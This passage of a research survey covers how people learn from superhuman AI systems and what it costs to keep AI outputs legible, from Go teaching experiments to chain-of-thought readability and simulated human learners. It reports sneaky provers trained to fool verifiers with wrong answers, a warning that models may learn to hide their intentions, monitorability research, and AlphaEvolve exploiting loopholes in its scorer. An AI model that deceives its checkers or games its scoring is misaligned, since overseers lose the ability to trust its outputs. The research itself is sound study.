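The experiment's obvious weakness is that it had no control group. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random into one set for before the teaching and another for after, but there were so few that the second set could well have been easier. The players may also have simply learned to distrust their first idea and look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players of this calibre already look for such moves. When they taught the student program, they used random positions as a comparison, to separate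 the benefit of a concept from the benefit of any good lesson. They ran no such comparison with people, so the experiment can't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires a self-taught group.

The sample is also very small, with only four people. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two. Since each score changes by a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for an average gain of 0.85. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues rightly call the result a proof of concept.

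Even if the players did learn, it is hard to say exactly what they learned. Schut and colleagues wrote the concept descriptions themselves, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, so they may have recognised an idea without trusting it.

### Passing a machine's strategy on

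What four champions learn in one sitting could be lost when they retire, so people also have to teach machine discoveries to others for them to become part of human knowledge. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,155 people who played an online game, in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*.

Players made ten moves through a network of connected points, winning or losing points with each move. The obvious approach was to avoid losses and collect about 200 points a move, for a total of up to 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach a region where every move paid 400. That gives

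3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

The better strategy is 750 points behind after three moves and doesn't pull ahead until the seventh, so people who judge by early results will abandon it. A simple learning program found this strategy within five minutes by training on 1,000 networks.

Brinkmann and colleagues created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three trained programs replaced three people in the first generation. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before attempting the same network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was new to them, so they had to learn a general strategy.

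Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, people learned it from the machines. Nine of these populations kept it until the last generation, and six lost it. About 87% of players chose the highest-scoring teacher available, which helped the strategy spread. The estimated advantage of the populations that began with machines fell from 405 points in the first generation after the machines to 229 points three generations later.

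Players did more than copy moves. In the mixed populations, which began with machines, about 30% to 50% of players mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach in writing, and this share held up across generations. Almost no one in the all-human populations mentioned it. This is stronger evidence of understanding than the Go data, though many players in the mixed populations never stated the principle.

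Machine discoveries don't always last this well. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an earlier experiment with a related task, an algorithm improved human performance only temporarily, and people copied it less than they copied equally successful humans. Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a strategy will last only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better.

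The range of strategies that satisfy all three may be narrow. In pilot experiments, people discovered the simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn those that required long and precise sequences of moves. The strategy in the final experiment, taking the early losses to reach the big rewards, can be stated in one sentence. The experiment shows that people can preserve one such discovery, but an open-ended system would keep producing new ones, each perhaps building on the last.

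### How far the lessons travel

Go and chess are unusually easy to learn from. People invented both games, and even the strangest strategy has to follow rules that a beginner can learn in an afternoon and that don't change while players study. A game ends within hours, and a program can grade any move in seconds. The grid engineers would have none of these advantages. They might see the benefit of a control rule only in a storm that comes once in ten years, and the system would have replaced the rule many times by then.

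Slow or unreliable feedback matters because people use results to decide what to learn. In simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, good strategies failed to spread or last when rewards were very noisy or learners were poor at telling which strategies did better. They give AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, as an example from outside games. It solved problems people had been unable to solve, but its discoveries haven't yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

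However, the teaching in these experiments was very basic. The grandmasters had limited time and saw lines of moves without explanation in words. They couldn't ask AlphaZero how it would have responded to their own ideas, an improvement Schut and colleagues suggest. The online players typically finished the experiment in about 14 minutes. Better teaching might let people learn harder strategies, but these results don't show how much harder.

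### A weakness that years of study missed

People can also learn how a system succeeds without learning how it fails. In February 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, according to ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions now humans are making a comeback*. He used a weakness that a second computer had discovered. The same strategy beat Leela Zero, which professionals had by then been studying for more than five years.

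Professionals had little reason to come across the weakness, because they study a program to learn what it does well in the kinds of position that occur in serious games. ZME Science attributes the failure to a kind of play that was absent from the programs' training, and strong players would rarely play that way either. A person could therefore get steadily better at predicting KataGo's moves in normal games without learning that an amateur could beat it.

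This means that the grid engineers might study each week's control rules and still miss the rare combination of events that would black out a hospital. They would also need a person or another program to search deliberately for failures. The Go case suggests that people can learn from such a search, since an amateur could exploit the weakness repeatedly after a computer found it.

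## What it costs in capability to keep outputs understandable

DeepMind trained AlphaZero only to win, so the grandmasters had to learn from whatever moves it played. A developer could instead train a system to produce things that people can follow, but it may then do its main job less well. If the grid system has to keep its control rules understandable, it might choose simpler but less accurate rules. It might need a second model to write explanations, which takes more computing, and the city would have to wait while engineers read them. The system might also discard an excellent rule because nobody could follow it, so the city would lose that discovery.

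Keeping outputs understandable can reduce accuracy, require more computing or take up more of people's working time, and developers can often trade one of these for another. An experiment that finds no loss of accuracy may therefore have used more computing or working time.

### Training a model against a weaker checker

The best-known measurement of the accuracy lost by keeping outputs understandable comes from a training method called a prover-verifier game. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to school mathematics problems with known answers. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, stands in for a person of limited ability and scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

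The prompt tells the prover to play one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. In both roles the prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover's solution must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. In one sneaky solution, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. Every step looks sensible, but the solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would be enough.

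Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct, until it learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They hold the verifier fixed and train the prover by reinforcement learning, giving it one of the two roles at random for each problem.
3. They usually end the round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's training data.

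Both models return to their starting state before the next round, so only the verifier's training data changes. It contains subtler tricks each time.

The reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the other attempts at the same problem in the same role. Here is how it works with invented scores:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
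|---|---|---|
| Correct, V′ = 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Incorrect, V′ = 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct or incorrect, V′ = −0.2 | −1 | −1 |

The last row may explain part of the loss in capability. A helpful prover that finds the right answer but presents it unconvincingly gets −1, worse than the −0.6 for a convincing mistake. The prover therefore learns to avoid methods it can't explain to a weaker model, even if they work. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect the two roles developed different writing styles, which let the verifier recognise the sneaky prover without checking any mathematics.

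### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the solutions were legible to people by recruiting 75 contractors and giving them 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors made 15,983 judgments and never learned which were right.

The researchers also trained a prover that was rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its writing was largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. The contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the original model's. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the prover often got wrong, where a human check would be most useful.

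Training against the verifier avoided this. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model. But it solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other prover's at 80%. This gap, the legibility tax, doubles the error rate from 20% to 40%.

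Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate how much accuracy a model must give up to stay understandable, because the prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read. Readers given ten minutes might have coped with the messier solutions, in which case a developer could keep the accuracy by allowing more time for reading.

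The size of the verifier also affected the result. Verifiers with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's compute gave similar results. At 1/10,000, training became unstable. On one problem that asked for a man's age, where the correct answer was 45, the prover wrote at length about "useful concepts" and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor tuning as the cause in either case. If the pattern is real, though, the method may stop working once a system is too far ahead of its verifier.

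### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried to make outputs understandable without losing capability by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get answers right, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, saw the problem and the solver's rough working, and learned to rewrite that working so that a small verifier could check it. The honest version of the translator had to keep the solver's final answer, while a sneaky version wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers, as in the original game.

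| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain together | 22.3% |

The translator reduced accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, or about one problem in this test. The joint model, which Kim and Lee trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had, was less than half as accurate as the solver.

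This is good but limited evidence that the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. The solver and translator had 7 billion parameters and the verifier 1.5 billion, which is very small by current standards, and the problems were again at school level. Kim and Lee showed that translation preserved accuracy, but they didn't test whether people found the results easier to read. They also acknowledge that the joint model had no space for rough working before it wrote its solution. Some of the gap between 22.3% and 56.9% may come from the solver's rough working rather than from separating solving from translation.

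The division also takes more computing. Two models must run for each answer, and the translator and verifier need their own training. This is probably worthwhile when errors are expensive, because computing gets cheaper over time while the losses from a wrong control rule don't shrink.

### What a translation can't guarantee

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The steps in between don't have to match or even be complete. In one test problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver worked out 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator wrote down the 42 and the 126 and then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. A reader has to supply the missing step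 to tell which solution is right.

Even a complete translation may not show how the solver found the answer. The solver might have matched the problem to a similar one in its training data, while the translator wrote a proper derivation. This does no harm in school mathematics, because a valid derivation justifies the answer however the solver found it. But it could mislead the grid engineers. Suppose the system found a rule that works only because a large factory closed last year, and the translator explained it by a general principle of load balancing. The engineers would learn the principle and expect the rule to keep working after the factory reopened. They would also predict the system's next rules badly, because the system never used the principle.

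Translation has a safety advantage, though. Kirchner and colleagues, who suggested translation as future work, warn that training a model to make its reasoning look good may teach it to hide its intentions. If a separate model writes the explanation, developers can leave the original reasoning as it is and inspect it when they have doubts.

### Readable reasoning under heavy training

Modern language models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before they answer. This reasoning is useful only if it stays readable. Developers train the models with large amounts of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and Kirchner and colleagues produced unintelligible solutions by training a model this way.

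The Chinese company DeepSeek saw a milder form of the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained without any human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then built a more readable model, R1, by starting with several thousand examples of humanlike reasoning and adding a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.

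| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |

The readable examples sharply lowered the model's scores, and later training recovered all of the loss on one test and part of it on the others. DeepSeek also trained R1 to write well and follow instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of readability on performance. Guo and colleagues tested the language reward separately and found that it slightly reduced performance.

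In other experiments, restricting a model to one language sometimes lowered its accuracy and sometimes raised it. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, blocked a model from using English when it answered questions in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on one set of mathematics problems but rose on questions from China's college entrance examination. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that reasoning only in Korean clearly lowered accuracy, and that a mixture of Korean and English usually did best. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), restricting models to Latin or Chinese script sometimes improved results, by as much as 110%. The effect seems to depend on how well a model already works in the language it has to use. Any loss is also fairly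 easy to avoid by letting the model mix languages, because a bilingual reader or a translation program can handle the mixture.

Words that have lost their ordinary meaning are a harder problem. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. Participants in *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagree about why. Some think reinforcement learning makes a model's language drift unless developers intervene, since nothing rewards the model for using words normally. Others blame the way OpenAI trained o3, pointing out that many other models, including more capable ones, reason in something much closer to ordinary English.

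One participant who had studied o3's transcripts reports that most of the repetition appeared during later safety training, although the meanings of words had drifted earlier. The participant also suspects that other companies' models look readable because their developers trained them to. Outsiders can't check this, so the dispute remains open. It matters because forbidding the drifted language would make the model much less capable if that language is a private shorthand that helps it think, but not if the language drifted for no reason.

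More recent work suggests that developers can repair some of the damage. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as one cause of uninformative reasoning, alongside suspected causes such as graders accidentally seeing the reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a stage of training that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output, so that each reveals more about the other. This training restored most or all of the lost information in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped models whose reasoning was undamaged. If the method works at scale, developers could keep reasoning informative partly through extra training. However, informative reasoning may still be hard for people to read, because the link could be strong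 even in text that only another model can follow.

### Short reasoning and complete reasoning

Even plain English can leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave weak models increasingly long portions of each piece and measured how often those models then reached the right answer.

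Among the 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to help weak models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked second to last in helpfulness. But the third most accurate, Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked first, so a model can be both capable and easy to follow. The models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that training for accuracy made the reasoning less helpful.

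Concise reasoning often helped less than long-winded reasoning. One model that ranked near the top for helpfulness averaged 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words), while a more concise model that ranked seventh averaged 686. A machine can process the longer version easily, but a person would need about eight times as long to read it. Developers who reward brevity to save people time may therefore remove what readers need, but if they reward completeness instead, the text may be too long for anyone to finish.

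### Models that are simple from the start

Developers could avoid having to explain a model by choosing one that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that this often doesn't reduce accuracy. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. Rudin reasons that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

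Her claim is most convincing for tables of data in which each column means something, such as age or income. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models with seven standard ones on 20 such datasets and found no strict trade-off. The readable models add up a separate curve for each input, so a person can see how the prediction changes with age or income. Her claim is less convincing for raw images and text, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself and a model has to build its own features.

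Critics also question whether interpretable models are as easy to understand as they look. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested people on models for public policy and found that black-box models could be as explainable as interpretable ones. Giving people more information about a model sometimes confused them. A simple model may therefore be no less accurate than a black box and still not give people the understanding it was chosen to provide.

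Rudin's argument is harder to apply to open-ended systems. It depends on the data allowing many good models, and nobody knows whether a new kind of power grid would also have many good designs or only a single strange one.

### Chess programs for weaker partners

Whether a system has lost capability also depends on who uses it. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess programs built to play in a team with much weaker partners. In one format, the strong or the weak partner is picked at random to move each turn. In another, one partner names a type of piece and the other decides where to move it.

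The new programs were weaker than a leading engine in ordinary chess, but their teams beat teams that paired the engine with the same weak partners. A top engine may steer towards a position that is winning only if somebody finds five difficult moves in a row, which a weak partner won't do. The new programs' adaptation to their partners would count as a loss in an ordinary chess rating, even though it helped their teams win.

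The grid system is also part of a team, since engineers have to apply its rules during emergencies. A slightly less efficient rule might give better results if engineers make fewer mistakes with it. The chess experiments support this only by analogy, because the weak partners were other programs, some of which imitated human players. A compatible program may also just keep its partner out of trouble without teaching it anything.

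### Searching for programs that people can read

Some systems search for computer programs instead of raw answers, and programs are at least written in a language people know. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, used a language model to vary short pieces of Python, kept the ones that scored best and varied those again. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works in a similar way but is much more powerful. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, but it can evolve files of hundreds of lines, which gives people more to read.

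Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in two modes. In search mode, it evolves programs that search for a good solution within a time limit, each starting from the best solution so far. This produced much better results than asking for a solution directly. People can't easily interpret the programs, but they can still study the mathematical object that the search finds. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves the problem at every size, which is harder but gives people a general pattern to examine. Showing the system fewer examples, all small, seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

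In one case, understanding an AI system's output led people to a better result. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite space such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians try to make these sets as small as possible. AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction that used complicated surfaces, which even another AI system had trouble analysing. The researchers replaced the surfaces with simpler ones and added some randomness, and their version beat both AlphaEvolve's and the best previously known construction.

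Understanding the outputs can still take a lot of time. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, watched 11 mathematicians run more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A single run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Reading 20,000 programs of 1,000 lines each, at a line a second, would take over 5,500 hours, or nearly three working years. Bäuerle and colleagues instead gave the mathematicians a dashboard with the best scores, a family tree of programs and pictures of the results. The pictures let people judge a candidate without reading its code but, like other translations, they can omit things.

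People may not need to read most of the programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four newer systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program typically had only four to six ancestors, so a person could read those to see how it came about and skip the rest. Each run had only 100 steps, and the best program from a longer search might have more ancestors.

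Reading solutions also has benefits that offset its drawbacks. AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting loopholes in the scoring program, and a mathematician who examines how a solution works might notice this.

### Where the cost is small, large or unknown

The evidence suggests that making output understandable reduces accuracy only slightly when a system can solve the problem first and explain it afterwards, or when many solutions are almost equally good. Accuracy falls most when the same text has to be both the system's working and its explanation, especially if the reader is much less capable than the system and has less than a minute. The doubled error rate comes from that situation and may not apply to other ways of making output understandable.

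Tests on school problems can't show how many discoveries a requirement of this kind would exclude, because the answers are already known and each has an explanation that a child can follow. A new proof or design may have no such explanation, in which case the translator couldn't write a good one.

Counting the designs excluded by a rule that people must be able to understand them doesn't show how much value is lost. Suppose a system makes 100 designs, 99 worth 1 each and one worth 200. If the most valuable design is the only one people can't follow, the rule rejects 1% of the designs and about two-thirds of the value. In an open-ended system the loss could grow, because later designs can't build on a discarded one. The count can also overstate the loss, since a simpler idea may lead to something better, as with the Nikodym set.

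An experiment could measure how much capability is lost by keeping outputs understandable. Researchers would give two copies of the same system equal computing, have only one of them discard results that people can't follow, and compare the best results from each. They would then give people several months and good explanations to study the results that only the unrestricted copy found. Results that people eventually understood would count as delayed by the restriction, and the rest as lost. Georgiev and colleagues' two modes come closest to this comparison, but the system looks for different things in each mode, so comparing them can't measure the loss.

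## Using a computer model of a human learner to score learnability

To discard results that people can't follow, a system needs a way to identify them. People can judge a handful of artifacts, but one person spending an hour on each of a million designs, at 2,000 hours a year, would need 500 years. A developer who wants learnability to affect what the system keeps therefore needs a proxy observer, a model used in place of a person.

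### What the model has to predict

The small verifier that Kirchner and colleagues trained was a limited kind of proxy observer, because it only scored whether a single solution looked correct. Learnability is about improvement, so a proxy has to predict how much better a given person would do after a given amount of study. Let S(p, a, h) be person p's expected score on new cases after studying artifact a for h hours. The number the system needs is

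G(p, a, h) = S(p, a, h) − S(p, a, 0).

In a hypothetical example, an experienced grid engineer can predict the effects of a new control rule in 40% of test situations before studying it and in 70% after five hours of study. A new recruit goes from 35% to 38%. The engineer gains 30 percentage points and the recruit gains 3, so a developer has to decide whose gain counts. Subtracting the score from before study also matters, because otherwise the system would get credit for designs that people already understood.

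### Knowledge tracing

Teaching software has long had to estimate what a student knows from a series of right and wrong answers. A standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it uses four numbers:

- The prior is the chance that the student knows the skill before practising, here 0.2.
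- The slip rate is the chance of a wrong answer from a student who knows it, here 0.1.
- The guess rate is the chance of a right answer from a student who doesn't, here 0.2.
- The learning rate is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up from one exercise, here 0.3.

Suppose the student answers correctly. Either she knew the skill and didn't slip, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or she didn't know it and guessed, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The chance that she knew it is therefore

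0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) ≈ 0.53.

The exercise may also have taught her something, so the model adds a learning step:

0.53 + (1 − 0.53) × 0.3 ≈ 0.67.

After a wrong answer, the two figures would be about 0.03 and 0.32.

The same numbers give the forecast a proxy observer needs. The chance that a student still lacks the skill after n exercises is 0.8 × 0.7ⁿ, so the expected share of right answers is 0.9 − 0.56 × 0.7ⁿ. That is 34% with no practice and 81% after five exercises, a gain of 47 points. If the learning rate were 0.05 instead of 0.3, five exercises would raise the expected share only to 47%, a gain of 13 points.

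The forecast therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, which researchers estimate from the answers of earlier students. If nobody has tried to learn a control rule, there are no such answers, and knowledge tracing can't estimate the rate from the rule itself because it uses no information about what the skill involves.

### Choosing the best examples

Machine teaching, the study of how to pick examples for a learner, does consider the material. It starts from a set C of rules that the learner thinks possible. A teaching set for one of these rules is a collection of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in C. The teaching dimension of C is the number of examples needed for the hardest rule, if the teacher chooses as well as possible:

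TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

A backup generator switches on at one of 100 levels of electricity demand and stays on at every higher level. An engineer knows this but doesn't know the threshold. If it is 63, a teacher can rule out every other threshold by showing that the generator is off at level 62 and on at level 63. (One example is enough if the threshold is at either end of the range.) The teaching dimension is 2, and it would still be 2 with a million levels. An engineer who saw the 100 levels in random order would need to see about 67 on average to get both of those examples.

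A slightly different question is much harder to teach. Suppose the generator works at every level except possibly one. To prove it has no fault, the teacher has to cover all 100 levels, since any level left out could be the faulty one. The teaching dimension is now 100. Go players who studied KataGo's strong moves had a similar problem, because no number of good moves could rule out a weakness in positions they hadn't seen.

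The teaching dimension is defined for an ideal learner, who starts with the right list of possible rules, remembers every example and draws every valid conclusion. An engineer who had never considered that the rule might be a threshold might learn little from levels 62 and 63. The measure also counts examples rather than hours. It is more useful for planning a lesson than for predicting how well a particular person will learn.

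### A simulated learner that works out rules

A program that works through a lesson can make some mistakes that an ideal learner wouldn't. In *Model Human Learners*, MacLellan (2025) proposes building such programs so that course designers can try out a lesson before they pay for an experiment with people. His simulated learner builds skills from worked steps and feedback. When it has no rule for a fraction problem, it requests a demonstration. If the tutor writes 6 in an empty denominator box, the program searches for arithmetic that gives 6, perhaps finds that the two denominators multiply to 6, and stores "multiply the denominators" as a rule for later problems. It then uses feedback to adjust when it applies the rule.

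MacLellan tested the program on two experiments that had already been run with people, without fitting it to their results. In one, 78 students practised adding and multiplying fractions, either in blocks of one type or in a random mixture. Students given the mixture made more mistakes during practice but did better on the final test. Simulated learners given the same sequences of problems showed both effects.

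In the other experiment, 202 people on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk had to discover the rule behind some number puzzles. For one group, only the correct procedure gave a whole number. For the other, some wrong procedures did too. The program came close to the human scores on the hard puzzles:

| Type of puzzle | People | Simulated learners |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct procedure gives a whole number | 19.1% correct | 19.6% correct |
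| Wrong procedures can also give whole numbers | 8.8% correct | 10.0% correct |

The simulation also cast doubt on the original explanation of the result, that people find whole numbers easier to calculate with. Whole numbers and fractions are equally easy for the program, yet it showed the same effect. MacLellan suggests that the cause was ambiguity. In one puzzle the answer was 4, which a learner could reach as 7 − 3, 2 + 2 or 2 × 2, so getting it right didn't show which procedure was correct. The better puzzles ruled out the wrong procedures, as a good teaching set does.

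The program predicted the size of the effects less accurately. Mixing the fraction problems multiplied the odds of a correct answer on the final test by 2.35 for students and by 7.75 for the simulated learners. The program began with no knowledge of fractions, so it got every first problem wrong, while students got 54% of them wrong. MacLellan suggests ways to give it prior knowledge, but these methods require human data.

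A more serious limit for new material is that MacLellan supplied the program's building blocks, the four operations of arithmetic. Everything in the two experiments could be learned from those. If a control rule depended on an idea outside these four, the program would fail to learn it, and a developer might wrongly conclude that people would fail too.

### How people use explanations

An open-ended system may give people an explanation with each artifact, so a proxy observer should also predict what people do with explanations. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) models this for a forward-simulation task. Participants saw five facts about a case, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content, and predicted which of two labels an AI model would give it. Other cases concerned people's incomes and types of forest. Some participants also saw bars showing how much each fact mattered to the AI's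 decision, and others saw signed bars, which also showed which way each fact pushed the decision.

The researchers asked 20 students to think aloud during the task to find out how people reason in it. Students shown signed bars roughly added them up. Those shown unsigned bars were less consistent. Some compared the most important facts with earlier cases, while others looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the facts, which is a mistake because a fact's importance depends on its value.

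CoAX turns these strategies into programs with an imperfect memory. A remembered case influences the next prediction with weight

e^(−αd) × Δt^(−0.5),

where d is how much the two cases differ, α is the person's sensitivity to differences, and Δt is the time since they saw the old case. Suppose a high-quality wine and a low-quality wine are equally similar to a new one, and the person saw them one minute and four minutes ago. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to ½, so the model gives "high quality" a probability of two-thirds. Memories that have faded too far drop out altogether.

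Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 335 people online. In each of two sessions, participants studied 10 cases and predicted the AI's decision 36 times. They saw their assigned explanation, if they had one, for half of those predictions. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to a participant's actual answer, calculated from the reported fit. Random guessing would give 50%.

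| Explanation shown | CoAX | Best standard machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 56% |
| Unsigned bars | 68% | 55% |
| Signed bars | 73% | 65% |

CoAX fits best in every row, but it has more adjustable settings than some of its rivals. On a score that penalises extra settings, where lower is better, it did slightly better than the others for the first two rows but clearly worse for signed bars, where it scored 25.7 and a simple neural network scored 21.3. About 14% of participants were closest to random guessing.

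Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoAX to each participant's answers, so these figures measure how well it describes people who have already done the task. They also used it to forecast how accuracy would change with 1 to 13 training cases or 1 to 9 facts per case. A proxy observer needs to produce this kind of forecast, but the researchers offer theirs as hypotheses and insist that real studies must follow. The strategies also came from watching people work with small tables of facts, so somebody would first have to watch people study any new kind of artifact.

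### Chess programs that imitate people

Chess has a record of many millions of human decisions by players of known strength, which most fields lack. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves people make, including their mistakes. Each network learned from players in one rating range. Because the networks were independent, they could predict that players at one level would find a good move, players at the next level would miss it, and players at the level above that would find it.

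*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original set of models with a single network that takes the position and both players' ratings as input. The predicted chance of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original set. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, also uses recent moves and correctly predicts 57.1% of the moves in a standard set of fast online games. *Otter* (2026) adds the time left on the clock as an input and also reports state-of-the-art accuracy. No model can reach 100%, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position.

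A developer could use such a model to estimate which machine ideas people could learn. Suppose the model predicts that players rated 1200 have a 5% chance of choosing AlphaZero's move in some position, while players rated 2000 have a 40% chance. People evidently pick up the idea as they improve. But the model's input is a player's rating, not hours of study. Players rated 2000 may differ from those rated 1200 in age, talent and years of practice, so the comparison doesn't show what a particular 1200 player would gain from an evening's study.

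Maia is even less informative when AlphaZero's move stays improbable at every rating, because people may be unable to learn the idea or may never have been taught it. The grandmasters in the experiment by Schut and colleagues solved more puzzles after brief teaching, but Maia has no input through which teaching could change its prediction. Maia is also weakest for the strongest players, where machine discoveries are likely to matter most. Maia-2 puts everyone rated above 2000 in one group. Maia-3 can represent ratings up to 5000, but the strongest people are rated about 3000, so its predictions above that level can't be checked against human play.

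### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is supposed to predict human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words, whereas Maia covers one game. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by further training a language model on 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. On average, its fit corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and on logical reasoning, which they had left out of its training.

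In most of these tests, Centaur saw everything a participant had done so far and predicted the next choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can be misleading. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A trivial model that expects people to repeat their last choice will usually be right, because people rarely switch. But if the model plays the game itself, it will stay with the first machine long after the swap.

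When Namazova and colleagues made Centaur play by itself, some runs never switched, though the comparison was with a standard model of learning in this game, not with people. In a second game, for which they had human data, people explored more when they had more rounds left, and Centaur didn't reproduce this. In a card-sorting test it made far more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself on the second game, but they reported that it explored about as much as people and earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people. The two teams used different measures, so matching people's average earnings evidently doesn't guarantee matching the pattern the game was designed to reveal.

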